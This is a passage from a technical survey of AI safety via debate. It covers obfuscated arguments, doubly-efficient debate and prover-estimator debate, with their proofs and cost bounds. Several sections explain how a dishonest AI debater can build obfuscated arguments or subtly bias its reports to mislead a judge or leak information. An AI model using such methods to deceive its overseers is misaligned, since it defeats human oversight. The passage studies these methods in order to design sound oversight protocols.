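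They also knew of no theory that explains why self-play should converge. Both debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles.

Their only experiment tested something close to perfect play. The judge was a network that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one that it had named in advance, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with pixels from the debate. The debaters chose each pixel with a search that tried 10,000 continuations and could consult the judge at every one, so the experiment couldn't show how well a trained network would approximate that play.

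Limited players also face a kind of hidden information. In theory both debaters can see the whole game, but a network with limited capacity cannot work out everything its opponent has. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater see the other's *activations*, the numbers inside a network as it computes. They expected this to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". But discovering a lie without being able to refute it turned out to be a serious problem.

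### A false claim whose flaw neither side can find

Now suppose Alice and Bob are both limited to polynomial time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use an example from Barnes to explain what goes wrong. The question is whether a number x is prime, and x is in fact the product of two long random primes.

Both debaters can tell that x is not prime by running the Miller–Rabin test, which builds on the fact that 2^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by an odd prime p. For example, 2¹⁴ leaves remainder 4 when divided by 15, which proves that 15 is not prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5.

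Alice claims that x is prime anyway. The smaller of its two prime factors is below the square root of x, so she splits the numbers from 2 up to the square root into q intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these q claims is false. Bob has to pick an interval, Alice splits it again, and they continue until one number is left for the judge to test.

If x has 2,048 bits and Alice splits the range in two each round, the debate takes about 1,024 rounds. If Bob guesses, he reaches the factor with probability about 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴. Otherwise the judge tests a number that does not divide x, and Alice wins. Bob can't do much better than guess unless he can factor x, because anyone with an efficient way to pick the right interval could play all the rounds alone and find the factor. Alice only has to calculate the ends of the intervals.

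The PSPACE theorem is still correct. For every x there is a right interval to pick in every round, and the rule that picks it is a function, so Bob has a winning strategy if he can use any function. If factoring is hard, no winning strategy for him runs in polynomial time. Access to Alice's activations wouldn't help him, since they don't contain the factor's location.

Filan (2021) asked Barnes in an interview whether Bob could just show the judge the result of the Miller–Rabin test. Barnes answered that Alice could then claim that the proof behind the test contains a mistake that she can't find because the proof is too long. In *Debate update*, however, Barnes and Christiano say they don't expect this particular example to defeat debate, because Bob could probably convince the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of x.

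Often the judge has no such clue. One debater presents a long argument, and the other says it contains a flaw but can't say where. If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody has shown a flaw, false arguments like Alice's win, and the protocol is not sound. If the judge instead rejects an argument whenever the opponent says there is a flaw somewhere, true arguments lose, and the protocol is not complete. Spot checks hardly help, because almost every step of the false argument passes, as does every step of the true one.

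### How to hide a flaw

Barnes and Christiano call such an argument *obfuscated* and show in formal logic how to build one for any false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that seems about 50% likely to be true. She then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Since F is false, exactly one of these two claims is false, but neither debater knows which.

She defends each claim in the same way with a new uncertain statement, B for "A is true" and C for "A implies F". This gives four claims, and again exactly one is false:

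| If A is | and | then the only false claim is |
|---|---|---|
| true | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| true | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| false | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| false | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

The arrow means "implies". An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. After 20 rounds, Alice's argument rests on more than a million claims, one of which is false. The method needs statements that neither debater can settle, but an unlimited Bob could settle every statement and read the false claim off the table.

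Bob's chance of finding a flaw by checking a random claim rises with the number of flaws. But even if 1,000 of the million claims were false, he would find one only once in a thousand debates. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would expose it if it were wrong, either because it is short or because it would take many flaws to make its conclusion wrong.

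### Obfuscated arguments between people

The problem first appeared in practice, in debates that Barnes and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 with people playing the AI systems. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asked whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and judges who knew less physics had to choose between them. The goal was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

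In the early free-form text debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points. Barnes and colleagues introduced fixed rounds that narrowed the debate to one claim at a time. Debaters then exploited ambiguous words, which led to cross-examination.

The next problem had no such fix. Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She was confident that without friction they had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

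By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that actually has about an even chance of being true. By repeating this, the debater gets either a true claim to defend or a set of false claims that nobody has refuted. The honest arguments looked fairly similar. Two that they wrote out had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step for the honest side to win.

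This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers wrote the arguments, judged by eye how hard the flaws were to find, and did not systematically test whether other experts could find them. Barnes told Filan that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown that you can in fact do this". The prover-estimator paper makes the stronger claim that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and is a likely outcome in some settings. The existence of such arguments is much more certain, because the primality example needs only the assumption that factoring is hard.

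### What is left for limited debaters

According to Barnes and Christiano, if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in *MA*, the class of problems where a "yes" has a short proof that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can check. MA is close to NP, and most theorists expect it to be far smaller than PSPACE or NEXP. Debate would then offer little more than checking a whole proof written by one debater.

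This would exclude much of what experts know. An expert can have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer but be unable, in any reasonable time, to write an argument for it that a layperson could check at every step. Barnes expects the same of a neural network, which may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the network would have to recall how well the rule worked on each part of the training data, and an efficient network would have discarded those details.

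Li and colleagues point out that obfuscated arguments defeat existing debate protocols even when the two debaters are equally powerful. Using the same weights for both, which Irving and colleagues suggested out of concern that Alice might be too strong for Bob, therefore does not prevent this. A protocol for limited debaters has to spare Bob the search for a hidden flaw, either by making Alice write out her whole argument, as in the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, or by letting Bob answer with probabilities, as in prover-estimator debate.

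## Debaters limited by running time

In *doubly-efficient debate*, Alice has to write out her whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed it in 2023 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. They model the debaters as programs and limit the running time of the honest debater but not the dishonest one. The protocol is "doubly" efficient because both the honest debater and the verifier must run quickly.

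### A time budget for the honest side

Alice, Bob and the verifier V are *oracle Turing machines*, which are programs that can query the human-judgement oracle in a single step. Alice argues that the answer to a question x is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. V outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins.

A *(P_time, V_time, q)-debate protocol* consists of V and one honest strategy for each debater. The honest strategies run in time P_time. V runs in time V_time and asks the oracle q questions. For some number c above 1/2 and some number s below 1/2, the protocol must meet two conditions:

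- Completeness: if the right answer is yes, the honest Alice wins with probability at least c against every possible Bob.
- Soundness: if the right answer is no, every possible Alice wins with probability at most s against the honest Bob.

The possible opponents include programs with unlimited running time, and a single honest strategy has to work against all of them.

In the 2023 version of the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues restate this definition as a game. For each question x, each player may choose any oracle Turing machine. Alice's payoff is the probability that V outputs 1, and Bob's is 1 minus that probability. The definition requires that the player with the right answer has a strategy that runs in time P_time and earns at least c (for Alice) or 1 − s (for Bob), whatever the other player does. The strategy class for both players is therefore all programs, and the time limit applies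 only to the honest strategy that the theorem guarantees.

When V asks the oracle a question, a person answers it, whereas a debater's query to the oracle stands for the debater's own prediction of what a person would say, based on what it learned in training. Only V's questions take up human time, and nothing forces a debater to report its predictions truthfully.

### Writing everything out and checking one line

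The debate starts from a program M, a set of instructions for answering the question, which may include requests for human judgements. T is the number of steps M takes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. In a simplified version, M requests a human judgement on whether each of 1,000 studies is free of clear methodological flaws, keeps a running count of the sound ones, and outputs yes if there are at least 500. This takes 1,000 judgements, 1,000 updates of the count and one comparison, so T is 2,001.

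The debate has three steps:

1. Alice writes one line for every step of M.
2. Bob names one line that he says is wrong, given the earlier lines it depends on.
3. The verifier reads only that line and the lines it depends on, and checks it. If the line is a judgement, a person makes that judgement. Alice wins if the line is right.

Suppose only 480 studies are sound, but Alice argues that at least 500 are. She can mark 20 flawed studies as sound, miscount, or write that 480 is at least 500. As with the gates of a circuit, a false answer requires at least one wrong line in her record, and Bob finds one by redoing each step. If Alice's answer is true, she writes a correct record, and Bob has no wrong line to name.

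| | 1,000 studies | 1,000,000 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Lines Alice writes | 2,001 | 2,000,001 |
| Lines Bob checks, at most | 2,001 | 2,000,001 |
| Bits Bob needs to name a line | 11 | 21 |
| Human judgements, at most | 1 | 1 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for every problem that a program with access to the oracle can solve in T steps. The honest debater needs O(T log T) time, only slightly more than it takes to solve the problem without a debate. The log T factor comes from writing down positions in a record of length T, which takes about log T bits each. The number of human judgements is constant, and the verifier's time is O(l log T), where l is the length of a question to the oracle. The honest debater wins every time, so honesty is a dominant strategy for whoever has the right answer.

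The verifier can be this fast because the rules allow cross-examination, which here includes reading only selected parts of the record. For debates without cross-examination, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the older method of halving the computation until one step is left. The honest debater's time and the number of human judgements stay the same, but the verifier must read about log T complete states of M's memory.

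M can also check a solution instead of finding one. In that case, Alice writes down her solution, for example a plan for the review with a justification of each part, and then the record of M checking it. The time budget doesn't include finding the solution, which the theorem assumes the honest Alice already has.

### Why a flaw has nowhere to hide

An obfuscated argument works because Alice can make claims that neither debater can check. In doubly-efficient debate, every line must be a single step of M. Bob has at most T lines to check, and he can check each one by doing the step himself or by predicting one human judgement.

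In the example of the 2,048-bit number that Alice falsely calls prime, M might try every possible divisor up to the square root. The record would then have about 2¹⁰²⁴ lines, which nobody could write. If M is instead the Miller–Rabin test, the record is short and Bob can redo it. Alice can't claim that a whole interval of numbers contains no factor, because no single step of M establishes that.

### Human judgements that vary

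People often disagree about questions such as whether a study has a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this disagreement with a random oracle, as if V picked a person at random to answer each question. M's output is then random too, and M counts as solving the problem if it gives the right answer with probability above 2/3.

Alice now has to state probabilities as she writes the record. For each step:

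1. Alice states the probability p that the next bit of the record is 1.
2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part.
3. Alice writes 1 if the result is at most p, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob may stop the debate and dispute p.

Suppose Alice says that three quarters of people would find a flaw in some study. If Bob stops the debate to dispute this, the verifier asks many people about the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters. If Bob never stops the debate, the verifier asks no one, and the last bit of the record determines the winner.

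In cross-examination, the copies can't see each other's numbers, so the random draw is uniform even if only one debater picks its number honestly.

The verifier can't detect very small errors in Alice's probabilities, and over T steps such errors could add up to a wrong answer. The theorem therefore requires M to be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if every oracle probability changes by at most δ, the probability that M outputs yes changes by less than Kδ. The share of 1,000 people who answer yes meets this condition with a small K, because a few changed answers hardly affect it. Computing whether the number of yes answers is odd requires a much larger K, because a single changed answer reverses the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that such a computation is hardly meaningful, since any survey of human opinion contains small errors.

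Under this condition, the honest debater needs O(K²T log T) time, the verifier needs O(K²) human judgements, and the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that probability. The proof sets d = 150K and shows that a report Bob does not dispute is very probably within 1/d of the truth. Together, the errors in such reports change the probability of a yes by less than K/d = 1/150.

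"Constant" here means that the number of judgements doesn't grow with T. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, the verifier settles a dispute by collecting 192d² ln 100 judgements, which is about 20 million for K = 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a sixth of that, about 3.3 million, is enough for the same accuracy. Running M directly takes at most T judgements, so with these constants debate saves human work only if M has millions of steps. If K grows as fast as the square root of T, debate saves no human work, however long M runs.

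*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* states and proves the theorem that the honest side wins in Lean 4, a language in which software verifies each step of a proof. The formalization counts questions to the oracle but no other computing time, and its constants differ from the original paper's.

### Many strategies win with the right answer

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, question whether a strategy is good just because it wins and leads to the right verdict. The protocol tolerates small errors in the reported probabilities, so many strategies win about equally often, and a debater can choose among them for its own purposes. In their example, Alice argues correctly that a bridge is unsafe, but picks evidence that also subtly points to neglected maintenance, which the judge did not ask about.

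In the paper's model, Alice knows a hidden fact Q, which is either +1 or −1. At each step she estimates the probability honestly and then adds ΔQ, where Δ is a small number. The paper proves that if Δ is below 1/(16d), an honest Bob almost never has grounds for a dispute. Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that M outputs yes.

The record also reveals information about Q. Ones are slightly more common in it if Q is +1, and the difference becomes noticeable after roughly 1/Δ² steps, as with a slightly biased coin. Holland and colleagues prove that the information about Q in the record grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it reaches a fixed share of the total information about Q. The proof requires every step to be uncertain, with a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. For K = 1, the bias Δ must stay below 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only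 after more than 5.7 million steps. With the constants in the proof, the leak therefore matters only in very long debates.

The result is consistent with the theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, because the verdict is still right. The result also depends on the random oracle. If human judgements are fixed, M determines every line of the record, and Alice has this kind of freedom only when she picks the solution that M checks.

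As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob also object that Alice's reports over the last W steps are biased on average. The verifier then tests all W steps. Alice wins at most one debate in 150 if her reports have a constant bias of 1/(d√W) or more, and still wins at least three in five if they are unbiased. Catching a bias of 1/(16d) takes a window of 256 steps, for which the verifier may need about 11 billion human judgements when K = 1. Alice could also evade the test by adding ΔQ at odd steps and subtracting it at even ones. Her average error would stay near zero, but she would leak about as much information. Holland and colleagues say that their remedy limits the one strategy they studied and does not make the record confidential.

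### Doing without the second debater

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate relies on two AI models with equal abilities, one of which is truthful. The objection about abilities has less force against doubly-efficient debate, where the honest debater can be far weaker than its opponent as long as it can carry out M. The objection about truthfulness still applies, because the verifier accepts Alice's answer if she writes a false line and Bob doesn't point it out.

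Chen and colleagues therefore look for protocols with a single prover. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol works for every computation that uses an oracle. If the answer depends on every judgement being right, the verifier would have to check all of them.

A single prover is enough for computations that Chen and colleagues call *robust*, where the answer stays the same if a small fraction ε of the judgements change. In the caffeine review, a dishonest Alice has to misjudge at least 20 of the 1,000 studies. If the verifier has people judge 150 studies at random, the chance of catching at least one of these errors is about 95%. The verifier can check the counting with an interactive proof, in which it questions the prover. The number of checks grows like 1/ε, so closer results need more checks. In a debate with an honest Bob, one check is enough however close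 the result is.

### The price of a complete argument

In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the need to write everything out "a significant sacrifice". An AI system that submits a pull request would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

Unlike debate between unlimited players, doubly-efficient debate covers only problems where a person with enough time could check a complete written argument of polynomial length. These are roughly the problems in P and NP, with human judgement added as an oracle.

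An argument of polynomial length can still be far too long for people to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post to the 2023 paper, returns to the rules of thumb that a model learns in training, and says that an argument people could check for one of these rules might be as long as the entire training set. The post also argues that, because human judgement is a kind of computation, people could in principle follow anything the AI computes with only a polynomial slowdown, but that polynomial might be n¹⁰⁰.

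Each line of the record also takes up tokens in a language model's context window. At 20 tokens a line, the review of 1,000 studies needs about 40,000 tokens and fits into a window of 256,000, but the review of a million studies needs about 40 million tokens, which is far too many.

An honest model must also predict human judgements almost perfectly. If Alice predicts each of the 1,000 judgements correctly with probability 99.9%, and her errors are independent, her record is free of mistakes only 37% of the time. When the oracle is not random, a single honest mistake lets Bob beat a true answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may credit AI systems with too much accuracy, and leave open whether debaters with an approximately correct oracle would be good enough. In their conference slides, they also list as future work the questions that human judges systematically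 get wrong, which a debater could exploit.

Alice can shorten the record by using her own rules of thumb as single steps and expanding only the step that Bob disputes. If her argument has 1,000 such steps, and each would take 1,000 steps to explain to a person, she writes 2,000 lines instead of a million. But Bob has to know which step is wrong, and if neither debater can tell, the obfuscated arguments problem returns.

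*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way for Bob to expose such claims. In the primality example, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. If she pretends to know and answers wrongly, he can show her the factor. This works only if Bob can make up questions whose answers he knows and Alice can't tell them from the real ones. The post gives a counterexample based on a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. If the problem is to find an input with a given property that the function maps to zero, Bob can't produce even one question together with its answer.

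A reader of the post objected that the fresh copy of Alice could answer "I don't know". The reply conceded that it was unclear how to formalise the similarity between questions that the method needs, and announced a different protocol with better properties.

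## Debaters limited relative to each other

In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater has a fixed time limit and Alice must write out her whole argument. In prover-estimator debate, neither debater has an absolute limit, and Alice can leave most of her argument unwritten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let Alice, the *prover*, take her strategy from any set of functions A. They limit Bob, the *estimator*, only relative to Alice, by bounding the size of a circuit whose gates may run her strategies.

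Running Alice once counts as one gate, whether she is a small program or a network with billions of weights. This way of counting also gives Bob access to what Alice knows. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which summarises the first version of the protocol, a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where her argument is flawed and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the set A stands for heuristics that both debaters can use, and that any result of this kind needs some form of the condition "B knows what A knows".

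### One debate, round by round

The debate needs a *decomposition* of width q and depth d, which splits a claim into q subclaims, each of these into q more, and so on for d levels, down to questions that a person can judge. The full tree has q^d such questions. A fixed *combining rule* determines the answer for each claim from the answers for its q subclaims. For example, with q = 3, the rule could be that a claim is true if at least two of its subclaims are.

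The protocol also has a parameter ρ (rho), at least 1, that sets how robust Alice's argument must be to errors in its subclaims. If the probability of each subclaim is off by at most ε, the combined answer may be wrong with probability at most ρε. The two-out-of-three rule meets this condition with ρ = 2.

A debate in the revised protocol of July 2026 goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question with yes or no. Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. The verifier draws yes or no with that probability, and Alice receives 1/ρ^(d+1) if the draw matches her answer.
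2. Alice declares Bob's latest probability too low, too high or about right. She then splits the current claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of true and false subclaims.
4. The verifier draws one combination using Bob's probabilities and applies the combining rule, which returns 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she receives this result minus Bob's earlier probability for the claim, multiplied by the weight of the round. If she said "too high", she receives the same amount with the opposite sign, and if she said "about right", she receives nothing.
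5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the current claim.

After d rounds of this, Alice makes one last declaration about Bob's probability, and a human judgement replaces the random draw. Bob loses whatever Alice receives. With ρ = 2 and d = 4, Alice's initial answer is worth up to 1/32, the four rounds have weights 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, and the human judgement has weight 1.

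The last question may be about a few lines of a long proof that nobody has written out. The verifier gets these lines from a copy of Alice that has seen only the original question, so Alice can't change the proof to suit the debate.

### A bug that neither side can find

Alice chooses the subclaim in this protocol, whereas earlier protocols required Bob to choose the flawed one. To get any reward, Alice must know whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.

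Suppose Bob's opponent claims that a program has no bugs. The program has three modules with three functions each, and a claim is true only if all three of its subclaims are. Both debaters know that exactly one of the nine functions has a bug, but neither can tell which. If Bob had to pick a module and then a function, he would miss the bug in eight debates out of nine.

In prover-estimator debate, he can state what he knows:

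| Claim | Bob's probability that it is true | How he spreads the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The program has no bugs | 0 | |
| A given module has no bugs | 2/3 | exactly one module is faulty, each with probability 1/3 |
| A given function in the chosen module has no bugs | 8/9 | each function is the faulty one with probability 1/9 |

Alice scores nothing at the start, because the draw always contradicts her answer. In the first round, every combination the verifier can draw contains a faulty module, which matches Bob's earlier probability of 0. In the second round, all three functions are sound with probability 2/3, which matches his probability for the module. At the end, Alice can say that 8/9 is too low. She then gains 1/9 in eight debates out of nine and loses 8/9 in the other, so her average gain is zero.

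If Alice knew which module had the bug, she could always pick another one and say that 2/3 is too low. But Bob can run her strategy before he commits to his probabilities, see which module she would pick, and raise his probability for it. Her choice may depend on his probabilities, though, so she may pick a different module once he changes them. Bob needs probabilities that are still right on average after she reacts to them. The main part of the proof shows that such probabilities exist and that a fairly small circuit can compute them.

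### The soundness theorem

For every strategy of Alice and every η > 0, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that there is a Bob whose circuit has O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²) gates and who limits Alice's average payoff to

P(Alice's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here n is the question's length in bits. The average is over questions, so Alice may still do well on some of them. The bound holds even if she splits the claim into subclaims that nobody can answer or uses an argument that is not sturdy.

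An honest Alice with a sturdy argument whose subclaims she can answer earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. With ρ = 2 and d = 4, this is 1/32, or 0.03125. If η is 5% of that, about 0.0016, an Alice who answers 90% of the questions correctly earns at most 0.0297, so she would do better to be honest. For an Alice who is right 95% of the time, the bound is 0.03125, which no longer shows that she would earn more by being honest. So η has to be a small fraction of 1/ρ^(d+1), which shrinks quickly as the debate gets deeper.

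### Probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth

The proof fixes Alice's strategy and then designs Bob's probabilities one round at a time. Let x be the question and the transcript so far, and let h(x) be the probabilities Bob gives to the 2^q combinations. Let g(x) be the true combination.

A *test* is a function f(x, z, h(x)) with values between −1 and 1, where z is a combination of answers. We average f twice, once with z drawn from Bob's probabilities and once with z equal to the true combination. If the two averages differ by less than δ for every test in some class, h is *indistinguishable* from the truth for that class.

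This is a version of *outcome indistinguishability*, which Dwork, Kim and colleagues defined in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) for predictions about individuals, such as a patient's chance of surviving for five years. Predictions that meet this definition can be far from the truth. Suppose half of patients are certain to survive and the rest are certain to die, but no efficient program can tell which patients are which. A prediction of 1/2 for everyone is then indistinguishable from the truth, though it is wrong by 1/2 for every patient.

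In each round, Bob's probabilities have to pass two tests built from Alice's strategy. One is her reward in the current round. The other depends on the subclaim she will pick. If that subclaim is true, the test equals the weight of the next step when she will call Bob's probability too low, and the negative of that weight when she will call it too high. It is zero otherwise.

Suppose Bob passes both tests in every round. The verifier draws z from Bob's probabilities, but replacing z with the true combination would change Alice's average reward by less than δ. The combining rule would then return the truth about the current claim, and Alice would earn only the amount by which Bob's earlier probability for that claim was off in the direction she named. Bob passed the look-ahead test in the previous round, so this amount also averages less than δ.

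Alice therefore gains less than 2δ in each of the d rounds. The start and the human judgement each add less than δ to what her answer earns her. The total excess is below (2d + 2)δ, and setting δ = η/(2d + 2) gives the theorem.

### Building Bob by gradient descent

To find probabilities that pass the tests, the proof uses *online gradient descent*, a method that improves a guess in small steps while the measure of error may change from one step to the next:

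1. Start by giving every combination the same probability, 1/2^q.
2. Look for a test that separates the current probabilities from the truth by at least δ. If there is none, stop.
3. For every x and z, change the probability of z by a small multiple of f(x, z, h(x)). Add it if the test averages higher on the true answers, and subtract it if the test averages lower.
4. Replace the results by the nearest numbers that form valid probabilities, and go back to step 2.

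Suppose there is a single subclaim and Bob starts by giving it a probability of 1/2. Alice calls this too low on half of the questions, and on those questions the subclaim is true 90% of the time. A test that returns 1 if she says "too low" and z is "true", and 0 otherwise, averages 0.45 on the true answers and 0.25 on Bob's probabilities. The next step therefore raises his probability on exactly the questions where Alice would say "too low". To find out whether a new question is one of them, Bob has to run Alice, so his circuit must include calls to her.

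The procedure stops because every step brings Bob measurably closer to the truth. For each question, take the differences between h and g on the 2^q combinations, square them and add them up, and then average over the questions. At the start this squared distance is below 1. If a test separates h from g by δ or more, a step of size s changes the squared distance by at most

−2sδ + s²·2^q.

With s = δ/2^q, this is a decrease of δ²/2^q. Moving to the nearest valid probabilities in step 4 can't increase the distance, because the truth is a valid set of probabilities. The distance can't fall below zero, so there are at most 2^q/δ² steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use steps that shrink over time and get the same bound up to a constant factor.

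This argument does not depend on the number of strategies in Alice's set. The search for a test may go through an enormous list, but Bob's circuit contains only the tests it found, of which there are at most 2^q/δ². If Alice had a thousand times as many weights, Bob's circuit would need no more gates, although each call to her would take longer. Gradient descent therefore avoids the factor of log|A| in the 2022 method of Dwork and colleagues, but introduces a second factor of 2^q.

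### Why nobody can run the construction

Step 2 needs the true answers to the subclaims, and computing them may take exponential time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure therefore proves only that a suitable Bob exists.

The finished circuit repeats the steps for whatever question it receives. The only part of it that depends on the true answers is a list of which test each step used and whether to add or subtract. In the example with q = 3, d = 4 and ρ = 2, δ is about 0.00016, so a round may take up to 330 million steps. If each step chooses between Alice's two tests, the list takes two bits per step, or about 80 megabytes per round. That would fit in the weights of an 8-billion-weight network, but the proof gives no way to find the right bits without the true answers.

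### How large Bob's circuit is

The bound of O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²) gates follows from the number of steps and the size of each. There are up to 2^q/δ² steps, where 1/δ² is proportional to d²/η², and each step evaluates a test of up to O(nq) gates on all 2^q combinations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add another factor of 2^q for stating the whole distribution. The procedure already keeps all 2^q probabilities at every step, so a tighter count could probably omit that factor.

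For q = 3, d = 4, ρ = 2 and η = 0.05/2⁵, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, the formula gives

3 · 2⁹ · n · 4² / (0.05/32)² ≈ 10¹⁰ · n.

The full tree in this example has 3⁴ = 81 questions. If Bob could predict a person's answer to each of them, he would do better to go through all 81 than to estimate.

A deeper tree does not help in this case. Since η must stay below 1/ρ^(d+1), Bob's circuit grows at least as fast as ρ^(2d), while the tree grows as q^d. With ρ = 2 and q = 3, each further level triples the size of the tree and more than quadruples the size of Bob's circuit. His circuit can be smaller than the tree only if ρ² is smaller than q and the tree is large enough to make up for the other factors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accordingly promise a polynomial saving for "very stable" decompositions, in which ρ is much smaller than q.

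A large q also makes the formula's value large, because of the factor 2^(3q). For questions of 1,000 bits, with ρ = 2 and η at 5% of the honest payoff, the best width is about 12. The value then falls below the size of the tree at depth 45, where the tree has about 4 × 10⁴⁸ questions. With ρ closer to 1, this happens at a much smaller depth.

The theorem is more useful against an argument whose tree is astronomically large, such as Alice's interval-by-interval argument that a 2,048-bit product of two primes is prime. With two intervals per round, q is 2 and d is about 1,024. If the debate's designers set ρ = 1.001, the honest payoff is about 0.36, and the formula gives a Bob of about 10¹⁵ gates who keeps an always-lying Alice's payoff below 0.02.

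With this choice of ρ, an honest Alice who argues in the same way about a number that really is prime also loses her guarantee. An argument that fails if a single interval contains a factor is far too fragile for ρ = 1.001, so she would need a less fragile one. Setting ρ = 2 would allow the interval argument, but the honest payoff would drop to 2⁻¹⁰²⁵, and Bob's circuit would have to be larger than the list of all possible factors.

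### Could a much smaller Bob do the same?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether Bob's circuit has to be this large. Cryptographers have studied a closely related problem, called *leakage simulation*, in which an attacker has learned a few bits about a secret. The leak does no harm if a simple program, the simulator, can produce fake bits that no efficient attacker can tell from the real ones. In a debate, the true answers to the q subclaims correspond to the leaked bits, Bob's probabilities to the simulator, and Alice's tests to the attackers.

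In *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input* (2018), Chen, Chung and Liao built a simulator about 2^ℓ/ε² times the size of its testers, where ℓ is the number of leaked bits and ε is the allowed error. They also proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, no simulator can do better if it only runs the testers as black boxes and meets one further mild condition. In *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023), Dwork, Lin and colleagues state this condition as calling the testers only on the input that the simulator itself received. They showed that leakage simulation and the basic form of outcome indistinguishability are the same problem. So under these restrictions, no predictor smaller than its testers can fool all of them. Pseudorandom generators, by contrast, can fool tests that take longer to run than the generator itself.

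The Bob in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof obeys both restrictions. He needs about 4^q/δ² evaluations of tests, and the lower bound for simulators is about 2^q/δ². With q = 3, a better construction of the same type could therefore save at most a factor of about eight in general, and would still need about 330 million evaluations per round. A particular Alice may be much easier to handle, because the lower bound applies to simulators that must work against a whole family of testers, while Bob faces one fixed Alice and two tests per round.

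Even without the black-box restriction, a small Bob cannot withstand a much larger Alice on every problem. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) describes a counterexample from Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009). For every circuit size s, there is a yes-or-no function that a circuit roughly n times larger computes exactly, but circuits of size s can hardly predict better than chance. If a subclaim is about the value of this function, an Alice of the larger size can compute it, while a Bob of size s can do little better than give a probability of 1/2.

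In this counterexample, the function depends on s. Dwork and Tankala proved that if the function is fixed first and s may depend on it, then for every yes-or-no function of n bits there is some size s at which a simulator with at most s gates fools all testers with up to s¹⁰⁰ gates, with an error of at most 1/10. Their construction starts with a small simulator. Whenever a tester with up to s¹⁰⁰ gates can expose it, the construction uses that tester to correct the simulator, which makes the simulator larger but more accurate. The maximum number of corrections depends only on the allowed error, so at some size no tester succeeds.

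In debate, this would mean that for each problem there is a size at which Bob can withstand a far larger Alice. But that size may be anywhere between n and n to the power 10³⁰⁰. It also differs from problem to problem, and a company that trains one model for all questions can't choose a size for each.

### Two networks of the same size

Brown-Cohen and Irving describe Bob as using compute "comparable" to Alice's. This is accurate in the complexity-theoretic sense, since for a fixed q the ratio of Bob's compute to Alice's is polynomial in n, d and 1/η, whereas in the older protocol obfuscated arguments can force Bob to do exponentially more work. In self-play, however, both debaters usually have the same weights and the same token limit. The strategies available to such a Bob do not include the circuit from the proof, so the theorem gives no guarantee for him.

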